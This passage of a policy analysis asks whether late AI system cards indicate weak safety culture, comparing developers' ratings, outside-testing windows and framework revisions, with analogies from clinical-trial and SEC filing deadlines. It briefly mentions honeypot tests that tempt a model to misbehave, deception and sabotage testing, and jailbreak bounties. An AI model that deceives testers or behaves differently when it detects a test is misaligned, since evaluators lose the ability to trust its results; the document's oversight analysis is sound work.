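SB 53 requires companies to keep their promises, but Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan and Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to make fewer promises. OpenAI faces an allegation partly because it promised something specific. Had it promised only to "consider" loss of control, there might be no allegation, but its cards would be no better. Any future count of broken framework promises will have to allow for how much each company promised, or it will favour companies that made the vaguest promises.

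### Card length

Page counts are the easiest way to compare cards published on time. Figures that circulated in July 2026 put Claude Fable 5's card at 319 pages, GPT-5.6's at 77 and Gemini 3's at 26. The first figure matches the count in the LessWrong review of that card, but the other two are unconfirmed. If all three are right, Anthropic's card is about four times as long as OpenAI's and twelve times as long as Google's.

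The ratios exaggerate the difference in disclosure. Anthropic's card covers two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The page count for Google's model card leaves out its separate safety framework report. OpenAI now publishes its cards as web pages, which have no fixed number of pages. A company that knew people were counting pages could also easily pad its card with benchmark tables.

Still, a gap of this size probably reflects a difference in content. It takes several pages to describe an experiment on deception or an outside tester's findings properly, and a 26-page document doesn't have room for many of them. A very short card is therefore a reason to look for what is missing, though a very long one deserves no credit until somebody has read it.

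### Tests of an earlier model

A card can be on time and include every expected section even though much of its evidence is about a different model. The Gemini 3 Flash card, for example, relies on Gemini 3 Pro's results.

The European code formally allows something similar. Signatories need not publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model, meaning one that presents no more risk than a model they have already assessed. SB 53 has no such category, but it requires only the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for, which may have the same effect.

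Requiring a full set of weapons tests for every small model would waste the time of people who could be testing the next large one. But reusing an earlier model's results has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1, and small errors can also add up when each card relies on the one before. If each new model is five per cent more capable than the last and the company treats each step as too small to matter, the fifth new model is 28 per cent more capable than the one the company tested.

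Reusing tests can also repeat mistakes, as happened with xAI's English-only refusal scores. Designing a new test for each model would have been more likely to expose the fault.

Under the EU code, if a developer deliberately changes a model already on the market in a way that triggers a new report, it must complete the updated assessment before making the change available. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe. California instead lets each company decide what counts as a substantial modification.

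### Results corrected after launch

In the summer of 2026, four cards from three developers needed corrections within a week of publication, including the cards for Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

The fourth was OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. Six days later OpenAI revised the alignment section to clarify which tests it had built after training the model. It also clarified how one of them, a honeypot test that tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training and to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Finally, it expanded its warnings to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

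These changes affect how much the results can be trusted. A model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving as well elsewhere, so readers need to know how closely the test and the training are related. Someone who read the card on release day could easily have become too confident in the model. The useful version of the section appeared six days later, although this did not change the card's official lag.

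Corrections are hard to use as an indicator. A high number could mean that the company rushed the card, or that it checks its work and admits errors. A company that never corrects anything may not be checking for errors. If assessors penalised every correction, they would encourage the silent edits that Zhu found in safety frameworks. Assessors would do better to record whether a correction changed a safety result and whether the company announced it, and to count only unannounced changes against the company.

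The EU code requires a changelog with a version number and date whenever a developer updates its Model Report. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for transparency reports. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. It does not specifically require developers to correct honest mistakes in a card.

### Scoring what a card contains

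AI Transparency Atlas and the Foundation Model Transparency Index already score what developers disclose. Such scores are more informative than a card's publication date, but most measure whether a company has addressed a subject, not whether the result is sound. For example, the Grok 4 Fast card would get full marks for reporting refusal tests, although the refusal score it reported covered only English.

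A short list of yes-or-no questions would be harder to satisfy with empty text, and two readers should usually agree on the answers:

- Does the card give a result for every severe risk that the company's own framework names? By Nolan and Forlini's account, the card for GPT-6 Astra does not.
- Did the company run its tests for severe risks on this model? Google did not do so for Gemini 3 Flash.
- Does the card name the outside testers and state when they had access? Google's expanded card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did neither.
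- Does the card state when the company finished its tests? The Grok 4 card does not.
- Has the company announced every later change to a safety result? xAI did for Grok 4.6, but not when it deleted the UK AI Security Institute's findings from the Grok 4 card.

A company could aim to score well on these questions too, but to answer yes to most of them it would have to do the work or lie about it, and SB 53 penalises large developers for lying. A company can improve its score on the first question by naming fewer risks in its framework, so an assessor should publish the number of risks next to the answer.

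The state laws may eventually make this kind of scoring easier. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Illinois's machine-readable summaries would let researchers compare risk results across companies without reading several hundred pages for each model. These comparisons will work well only if companies use similar categories, which none of the three laws requires.

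### Does a deadline reward thin or hurried cards?

One objection to legal deadlines is that a company would break the law by publishing a careful report two weeks after release, but comply by publishing a few vague pages on release day. If launch dates are fixed and safety staff are busy, the deadline will produce shorter cards with more mistakes.

This argument has some merit, because SB 53 sets a precise deadline but very loose requirements for contents, and people under pressure will naturally meet the precise requirement first. Judging by the corrections of summer 2026, teams seem to have finished the documents in a hurry.

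But developers published thin cards before the law, too. Google's six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late as well as short, and AI Transparency Atlas found wide gaps in safety reporting in 2025, when no American deadline existed. Anthropic has kept publishing cards of 200 to 300 pages since SB 53 took effect, so the deadline evidently does not prevent long cards. More time does not guarantee accuracy either. SpaceXAI published the Grok 4.5 card six days after release and still had to replace its hacking comparison.

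The objection also assumes that the launch date cannot move. SB 53 requires only that a company not release the model before its card. A company that needs two more weeks for the card can release the model two weeks later. If it rushes the card instead, the cause is its product schedule, and the law has only forced it to make that choice in public. Before the law, it could keep the launch date and publish the card late with little consequence.

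Someone deciding whether to build on a new model is better off with a six-page card on release day and the full report a month later than with no card for that month. The danger is that the company treats the short card as meeting its legal duty and never publishes the full report. The EU code partly addresses this, because a signatory that sends the AI Office an interim report must still send the full one within 15 business days. A public version of that rule would suit California better than its present rule. It would require developers to publish the main risk results on release day and the complete card by a fixed date afterwards.

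## Whether lag agrees with other evidence of safety culture

If late cards are a sign of weak safety culture, the companies that publish them will probably also give outside testers less time, break more of their own rules and treat staff worse when they raise concerns.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are the obvious companies to compare, since each has at least one card with a confirmed date and several outside groups have graded all or most of the five. It is hard to find a grade that does not already count cards, because assessors work mainly from what companies publish, and a system card is often a company's most detailed safety document. A rating that counts cards towards the grade will tend to agree with a measure of late cards, whatever the company's culture.

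### Ratings that reward publication

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the clearest example of this problem, because its scores out of 100 measure only what companies disclose. IBM scored 95. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in the middle. xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, neither company shares any information about its training data, its models' risks or the steps it takes to reduce them.

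xAI's low score agrees with its late cards, but almost by definition, since a company that publishes nothing about a model's risks has no system card for it. The score is also for Grok 3, so it gives xAI no credit for the card it eventually published for Grok 4. Stanford CRFM lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that submitted their own reports to the index, while the researchers had to prepare the reports on Anthropic and xAI themselves. A company that fills in its own report can probably add facts that are missing from its card, so part of the gap may reflect who cooperated.

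Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on incentives across the industry. If so, a late card is evidence about the company, but perhaps only about its attitude to openness. Openness and safety do not always go together. IBM has the highest transparency score, yet a year earlier Wang and colleagues gave it zero for its commitment to protect model weights, the files someone would need in order to steal a model.

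Cards have much less influence on the scores that Wang and colleagues gave for promises to the White House. OpenAI came first, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3 per cent. At most seven of those were on public reporting, so it met at least 18 of the other 23, or 78 per cent, and its high score does not depend on cards. Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored at least 60 per cent, against an average of 53 per cent and a low of 13 per cent for Apple. The comparison is still circular in a broader sense, because the researchers used only information that the companies had published about themselves. A company that did good work in private got no credit for it.

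Because the evidence ends in 2024, the scores can be tested as a forecast of the 2025 disputes, and they were a poor one. Within four months OpenAI, the top scorer, had published one card late and decided against publishing another, and Google, also among the top six, had been late with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the forecast had little chance to succeed, because many of the low scorers, such as Adobe and Palantir, release few or no frontier models and so had little opportunity to be late. xAI, the worst of the three cases, had no score because it never signed the commitments. Someone who treated that as a bad sign in January 2025 would have been right.

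### Grades that leave cards out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by scoring only safety frameworks. It compares twelve companies' frameworks with 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54.

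Risk culture is one of six parts of the governance section, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. One criterion in that section is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all scored zero, so xAI did no worse than OpenAI by this measure.

These scores rate what companies have promised in writing, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not do what they have written. This is a particular problem for culture, because a company can commit in its framework to a culture in which staff speak up and then ignore those who do.

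The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65.

| Area | Use of system cards | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
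|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Main source of evidence | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Information sharing | Rewards other publications | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Safety frameworks | Rewards published frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | Mostly research and strategy | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Current harms | No card indicator | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Governance and accountability | No card indicator | B | C | C− | D+ | F |

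The last two rows are a useful check because publishing a card does not raise a company's score in them. The averages for those two areas alone are 2.85 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.85 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and zero for xAI. The companies rank in the same order as in the full index, so that order is not a direct result of credit for publishing cards.

They could still influence it indirectly. The reviewers received the evidence for every area, and a reviewer who has just read that xAI barely tests for dangerous capabilities may grade its governance more harshly. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, so reviewers had less to give it credit for. The institute concedes that its focus on observable practices may lead it to undervalue safety culture.

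The order at the bottom also changed between editions. xAI fell from fourth in the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered in December, to seventh in July, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Part of the change may come from the method, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work to the current harms area, where xAI received an F. The December grades came after the 42-day wait for Grok 4's card, yet the reviewers put xAI above Meta, which had published its Llama 4 card on time.

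### Five companies are too few

The natural way to test agreement is to rank the companies by lateness, rank them again by some other measure and compare the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the difference, d, between each company's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

With five companies this becomes 1 − Σd²/20. Two identical rankings give a correlation of 1, and two opposite rankings give −1.

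Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways. If lateness were unrelated to the other measure, every ranking by lateness would be equally likely, and only two would exactly match or exactly reverse the ranking on the other measure. The two-sided p-value for either result, meaning the probability of a result at least this extreme in either direction by chance, is therefore 2/120, or 0.017. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05, and swapping two neighbouring companies in a perfect match or reversal would raise the p-value above that threshold.

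| Difference between the two rankings | ρ | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| One pair of neighbours swapped | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| Two separate pairs of neighbours swapped | 0.8 | 0.13 |

It is too late to use a one-sided test for these companies, because the researcher would have to choose it before looking at the rankings. Such a test is arguably justified in principle, since the theory predicts only that late companies do worse. Rankings that differ by a single swap would then pass, at p = 0.042.

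The two editions of the AI Safety Index show how strict the requirement is. December and July rank the five companies in the same order except that xAI and Meta swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.9 and a p-value of 0.083. The test cannot establish that the index agrees with itself seven months later, even though the panel and indicators had barely changed. It is therefore very unlikely to establish that lateness agrees with any other measure of safety culture.

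The incomplete record of late cards does not show that lag agrees with the July index. Anthropic and Meta have no late or missing cards, but each has only one dated release. Cards were late or missing for three of xAI's seven dated releases, three of OpenAI's five and two of Google's three. When the developers are ranked by these shares, the correlation with the index is only 0.05. This comparison is unfair to OpenAI and Google, because the list of their releases over-represents those that drew complaints. If a complete count put xAI last, as most critics would expect, behind Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI in that order, the correlation would rise to 0.6, but the p-value would still be 0.35.

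Meta is the main obstacle to a match between lateness and the July index. For a perfect match, a complete count would have to find Meta late more often than both OpenAI and Google, and nothing in the record suggests that. Leaving Meta out because it has only one dated release could not produce a significant result at the usual 0.05 level, since even a perfect match among the four remaining companies has a p-value of 0.083.

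Trying several scorecards makes a chance match more likely. With four unrelated scorecards, the chance that at least one would perfectly match or reverse the lateness ranking is 6.5 per cent. Comparing more companies would help more than adding scorecards. With nine, the number in the AI Safety Index, a correlation of about 0.7 would be statistically significant. But that requires comparable cards for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and many Chinese model cards include no safety tests.

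### Time and access for outside testers

Comparing what companies do is more informative than comparing their grades. How long a company lets outsiders test a model before release is a particularly good indicator, because an extra week of testing may delay the launch, and the testers may find a reason to delay it further.

The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, made with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked. METR is a nonprofit that tests how well models can act on their own, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

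| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
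| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The median for OpenAI's five entries is two weeks, and Anthropic's four entries are all about a week or less. On this evidence, Anthropic gave outsiders the least time, although it has the best reputation for publishing cards. OpenAI, which has had several late or missing cards, gave them about twice as much.

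Claude Opus 4.6 is the most striking case of short external testing. Under the European code of practice, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most tests of this kind, but the UK institute had three. The American government's testing centre had one week. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, received its first version of the model 12 days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. By contrast, OpenAI gave METR its first version of GPT-5 four weeks, or 20 business days, before release.

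This evidence is limited, partly because the testers had different jobs. A week may be enough to run a standard set of biology questions but far too short to design new experiments on deception. The table also includes only models for which somebody disclosed the time, and a short period that a company discloses is better than one that nobody can check. Anthropic reported the three working days in its own system card, whereas xAI's card for Grok 4.1 doesn't specify any outside testing before release.

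Still, other evidence also favours OpenAI over Anthropic on outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised OpenAI for the range of its outside testers, and one described Anthropic's outside testing as "minimal". OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the institute that the longest they had given any tester access to their current flagship model was two to three weeks.

A developer's staff may also start using a model before its release, so even testing that finishes before release can come after internal use has begun. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many OpenAI staff had begun using it. Outsiders finished testing Meta's Muse Spark before broad internal use began, so Meta did better than OpenAI on this point despite its much lower overall grade.

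*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information. OpenAI and Google DeepMind confirmed to the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their cards include about outside tests. A long testing period is therefore less valuable if the company can leave out what the testers found.

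Developers rank closer to their usual order on the rewards they offer outsiders for finding ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got past GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. xAI pays for reports of security flaws, but its programme explicitly excludes model behaviour.

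None of the five companies had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations for its flagship model in the index, or run a controlled trial to see whether that model made people better at causing harm. Both practices are arguably better signs of how seriously a company takes safety than the date on a system card, but they don't distinguish these companies from one another.

### Edited and broken promises

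Safety frameworks offer another test, since a company that is careless about publishing its findings might also be careless about disclosing changes to its framework. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether the company's own account of each revision disclosed every material change. The accounts did not disclose 64 per cent of the changes. The figure falls to 30 per cent if a change counts as disclosed whenever the account mentions the kind of commitment involved, even without explaining what happened to it.

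Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not mention 70 per cent of the weakenings but only 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations. In a large organisation, the people who write the list of changes may not know about all of them, but then they should omit weakenings and strengthenings equally often. Alternatively, the organisation may keep up rules for display that have little connection with its actual work, which would give it a reason to hide weakenings. The results fit the second explanation better. The pattern of omissions is closer to evidence about culture than a publication date is, because it indicates which facts companies prefer not to mention.

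Of the five companies, Anthropic is clearly the best at documenting changes to its safety framework, and xAI is clearly the worst. Anthropic has published a full marked-up comparison with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. xAI has revised its framework four times and explained none of the revisions. OpenAI, Google and Meta are in between, with a list of changes or an announcement. A Claude model did the first round of Zhu's coding, which could have biased the results toward Anthropic, Claude's developer, but anyone can check whether a company published a marked-up comparison.

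A developer can be open about a change that weakens its safety commitments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, and a pause now depends partly on what its competitors do. Anthropic published the comparison as usual, so it would pass any test of prompt and honest documentation even though it greatly weakened a promise that many people cared about. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments.

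Even Anthropic is not fully open. A second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, includes an itemised list of changes across four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the list against them.

xAI has the worst record on keeping to its framework. It had promised in Seoul to publish one by the February 2025 summit. It produced a draft, said that a revised version would follow within three months, and published the new framework on 20 August, about three months after its own deadline. This supports the idea that lateness is a habit at xAI, since the Grok 4 card appeared late on the same day. It is not entirely separate evidence, however, because the company may have been holding one document back for the other.

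Soon after publishing its framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 and violated the framework's terms, The Information reported, citing company documents. AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation, and its founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, said xAI was "trying to do so quietly".

Grok Code Fast 1 is a serious problem for using lag as a measure of safety culture. Its card is dated before its release, so xAI does very well on that measure, even though it was reportedly breaking its main safety policy at the time. Such a breach is much more worrying than a late card, because the policy exists to stop the company from releasing a model that fails the company's own tests.

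### Staff and safety incidents

Employees know more about a company's culture than outsiders do, but few speak publicly. To assess whether they could safely raise concerns, the Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy forbids retaliation. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

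The differences between the first three are too small to mean anything, and their policies have different faults. Anthropic scored full marks for letting anonymous staff exchange messages with an investigator, and OpenAI scored zero. OpenAI scored full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days, where Anthropic scored zero, and for giving feedback within three months. All five scored zero for monitoring for retaliation after an investigation ends. xAI's score is less certain than the others because it relies on answers to an earlier survey, and the institute gave zero wherever it found no information.

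How a developer treats people who complain is a better guide to its safety culture than its policy on complaints. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had fallen short of their own policies. They cited an allegedly retaliatory dismissal at OpenAI, complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, and Meta's enforcement of an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. Meta, whose record on system cards is clean but very short, fared worst of the three.

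This evidence is biased because staff who feel able to complain will do so more often than staff who are afraid to, so a lack of reports from xAI would not be reassuring. Some of the allegations are disputed, and others concern military contracts or workplace conduct rather than the safety of a model. The allegations are enough to cast doubt on a company's written policy but not to rank five companies.

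Safety incidents are even harder to compare. The institute's record includes serious incidents for all five companies, from lawsuits over deaths to misuse by hackers. xAI received the worst grade of the five for current harms, partly because of how people had abused its image generator. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in more serious incidents than a little-used one, even if each conversation is equally safe. Companies also report some misuse themselves, as Anthropic did when it caught hackers using its coding tool, and a simple count would make them look less safe for doing so. Incidents are weak evidence either way until somebody can adjust the counts for usage and differences in reporting.

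### Agreement at the extremes

The table compares the record on system cards with the other measures of safety culture. The figures for late cards include missing cards and cover only releases with known dates.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late cards | 0 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 7 |
| White House promises kept (Wang and colleagues) | 60% or more | 83% | 60% or more | 60% or more | Never signed |
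| Executive in charge of risk (Stelling and colleagues) | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transparency score, of 100 | Middle group | Middle group | Middle group | Middle group | 14 |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Whistleblowing policy, of 10 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Known time for outside testers | 3 working days to 8 days | 7 days to 3 weeks | Up to 3 weeks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
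| Account of framework changes | Full comparison | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |

Lateness matches the other measures in the table best for the developers at the top and bottom. Anthropic has no known late cards and leads on most of the other measures, while xAI has several and is usually last. Even this match is weaker than it looks, because xAI does not have the highest share of late cards in the table. It seems worst on lateness mainly because people remember Grok 4.

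Among mid-ranked developers, lateness does not match other evidence of safety culture. Meta would look much safer than OpenAI if judged by its cards alone, but the AI Safety Index puts OpenAI ahead in all six areas, including the two with no indicator for cards. Its reviewers also criticized Meta more harshly for how it treats staff who speak out. A longer record might change Meta's position on lateness, but OpenAI's known lapses already conflict with its relatively good grades. The same is largely true of Google.

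The rankings' agreement on the first and last companies could also be luck. A random ordering of the five companies would have a one in 20 chance of getting both right. The match is also weaker evidence than it would be if the prediction had come first, because Grok 4 was one of the cases that led people to propose lateness as a sign of safety culture. xAI's poor results on other measures are therefore not a fresh test of the idea.

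Anthropic and xAI, the exceptions at the ends, both published system cards on time, meeting the deadline that outsiders can see most easily. But the UK institute's testing of Anthropic's model lasted three working days, and xAI reportedly breached its own framework. An assessor should value knowing how long outsiders tested a model, or whether the company followed its own rules, over knowing when the card came out.

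## What late reporting predicts in medicine and finance

Nobody seems to have tested whether developers that publish system cards late later cause more harm. Researchers have studied late reporting in clinical trials and company accounts, where thousands of organisations face legal deadlines. Late accounts are a fairly good warning of trouble at a company. In medicine, researchers know a lot about who reports late but much less about what happens afterwards.

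### Clinical trials

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of the primary completion date, which is when the last participant is examined for the main outcome. People disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered, until a federal rule settled the question. Results were first due under that rule in January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

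*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials the researchers could identify as due to report results by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them on time (41 per cent) and 964 late, and had not reported the other 1,523. The median time from a trial's primary completion date to reporting was 424 days, which is 59 days past the deadline. These figures exclude 666 trials whose sponsors had official permission to report later.

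Drug and device companies' odds of reporting trial results on time were about three times those of sponsors outside industry and government, such as universities, after adjusting for other differences between the trials. The US government, which has no product to protect, reported only 31 per cent of its own trials on time. If sponsors were late mainly because they wanted to hide results, companies should have done worst, since a bad result can cost them sales. The difference by size was even larger, with sponsors in the top quarter by number of registered trials having about 12 times the odds of those in the bottom quarter. If a small sponsor reported 10 per cent of its trials on time, for example, 12 times the odds would mean about 57 per cent.

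This looks like a difference in administrative capacity. A large company has staff who do this work every week, while a professor running a single trial may never have used the registry. A comment published by the University of Oxford proposes a senior "transparency officer" to help investigators overcome obstacles to reporting on time.

But capacity partly depends on attitude, because an organisation decides how many people to hire for the job. DeVito and colleagues think the poor reporting record probably reflects a lack of enforcement. They found no evidence that the FDA had fined anyone, although they estimate it could have collected more than $4 billion. A sponsor that risks nothing by reporting late has little reason to pay for a transparency officer unless it cares about the rule.

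Once trials were overdue, however, those sponsored by companies were more likely to stay unreported. Perhaps a company with a department for this work seldom misses the deadline by accident, while a university is often just slow. The study has no evidence on motives, so this is a guess. If it is right, a missing report from a well-staffed organisation would be more suspicious than a late one from a small team.

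A newer audit, *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025), covers 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Only 46 per cent had summary results in the registry. When journal articles, abstracts and posters are also counted, 58 per cent of the trials had reported results within two years and 81 per cent within five. Checking only the registry would therefore greatly overstate how many trials went unreported. Many of the trials finished before the federal rule applied, so the audit is not a test of the rule.

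When no law sets a deadline, late reporting can be so common that it doesn't distinguish one organisation from another. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about nine in ten trials whose results were due under international good practice had no summary results, 1,468 trials in all. American law required results for only four of those 1,468. The trials that did have results had taken 981 days on average to report them.

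These audits link late reporting to the type and size of the sponsor, but none of them checked whether sponsors that report late also run less safe trials.

### Late annual reports and weak controls

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It is due 60, 75 or 90 days after the end of the financial year, depending on the company's size. A company that can't meet the deadline must file a notice, Form 12b-25, no later than one business day after it. In the notice, the company gives the reason for the delay and states whether it expects to file the report within a 15-day grace period. If it files by then, the SEC treats the report as on time. The form was still in the federal rules in June 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 249.322 Form 12b-25*.

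Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2012) examined 38,414 annual reports for 1999 to 2006 in *Did accelerated filing requirements and SOX Section 404 affect the timeliness of 10-K filings?* and found that 9 per cent were late. From late 2004, larger companies had to disclose any material weakness in their internal controls (the checks that keep accounts accurate), and an auditor had to give an opinion on those controls. Among these companies, 63 per cent of late filers disclosed a weakness, compared with 7 per cent of punctual ones.

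About half of the companies with weak controls filed late, compared with 4 to 6 per cent of the rest, so lateness was roughly ten times as common among companies with weak controls. In the earlier invented example of a careful and a careless AI developer, the ratio was only four.

However, auditors have more work when controls are weak, and the weakness appears in the late report itself. Lateness was a symptom of a problem the company was already dealing with, more than a predictor of a new one. The notice was still useful to investors because it came before the report.

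Shorter deadlines did not make well-run companies file late. The SEC cut the filing deadline from 90 to 75 days for larger companies in 2003, and to 60 days for the largest in 2006. Impink and colleagues found no increase in lateness from either cut after allowing for a scandal over backdated stock options in 2006. The share of late reports doubled from 7 to 14 per cent in 2004, when the rules on internal controls took effect, but companies with weak controls accounted for the increase. Lateness also tended to recur. Of the late filers, 32 per cent had been late the year before, compared with 5 per cent of punctual companies.

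### What happened to late filers afterwards

*SEC Filings, Regulatory Deadlines, and Capital Market Consequences* (Bartov and Konchitchki, 2017) followed 2,115 companies after their first notice of a late filing, about half for annual reports and half for quarterly ones. In the five days around the notice, share prices fell 2.4 per cent further than expected from general market movements, then roughly another 13 per cent over the next 180 trading days. Within two years, 16.2 per cent of the companies had left their stock exchange for reasons other than a merger, compared with 6.9 per cent of companies in general.

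Many of these companies were already in difficulty, and 44 per cent were reporting losses, so the delistings alone don't prove that lateness gave investors any information beyond what was in earlier accounts. The later fall in share prices is better evidence, because prices should already have reflected the known losses, though estimates of "expected" returns become less reliable over such long periods.

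A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is a closer parallel to a faulty system card. *Late for a very important date* (Cao, Chen and Higgs, 2016) compared late filers with similar companies that filed on time, and found that the late reports were more likely to need restating. The difference largely disappeared when the auditor was one of the four biggest accounting firms, especially if a large office that could assign extra staff did the audit. A late document is apparently less worrying if a capable outsider has checked it.

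Late filers may have been dishonest or short of staff. Gillette, Jayaraman and Zimmerman (2017), in *Accounting Restatements*, tried to separate these explanations. They estimated how much a company had invested in its accounting department from how many days before the deadline it filed and how many spelling mistakes its report contained. Of the companies in the bottom tenth by estimated investment, 7.3 per cent had a restatement in the following year, compared with 5.7 per cent in the top tenth. In a stricter comparison, based on changes in companies' deadlines, the figures were 8.2 and 4.5 per cent.

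The measure predicted restatements due to error, but it did not predict those involving fraud or other irregularities after the researchers allowed for managers' incentives to misreport. Because the measure combines two clues, the result can't show how much timing contributed by itself, but it suggests that lateness is a better sign of understaffing than of lying. Understaffing would still matter at an AI developer, because a company that values safety should employ enough people to test its models and write up the results. This method would pick out documents like the Grok 4.5 card, which was late and had clerical mistakes.

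### Whether the stated reason mattered

Bartov and Konchitchki sorted the notices by the reason managers gave. The last column of the table shows how far share prices fell, relative to expectations, from the third to the 62nd trading day after the notice.

| Stated reason | Average delay | Later fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting problems | 41 days | 1.1% (not statistically significant) |
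| Corporate events, such as staff turnover | 13 days | 7.3% |
| Unclear | 11 days | 8.6% |
| Accounting problems and corporate events | 31 days | 9.9% |

Companies that blamed only accounting problems for a late report took longest to file it, but their shares held up best afterwards. Investors could apparently judge an accounting problem when they heard of it, whereas bad news came out later when the reason was vaguer. The length of the delay was a poor guide to how much worse things would get. Impink and colleagues likewise found that, among notices with a single type of reason, those with no meaningful explanation caused the largest immediate fall in share prices, 1.4 per cent.

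Jian Cao said the risk of poor accounts persisted even when a company's explanation for filing late was innocuous (quoted in Mallinder, 2017, *Missing SEC Filing Deadlines Has Major Implications for Companies and Their Investors*). In Bartov and Konchitchki's study, about 87 per cent of the companies promised to file within the grace period, and 36 per cent of those failed to. Share prices fell more at the time of the notice for the companies that later broke that promise, so investors seem to have had some idea which promises to doubt.

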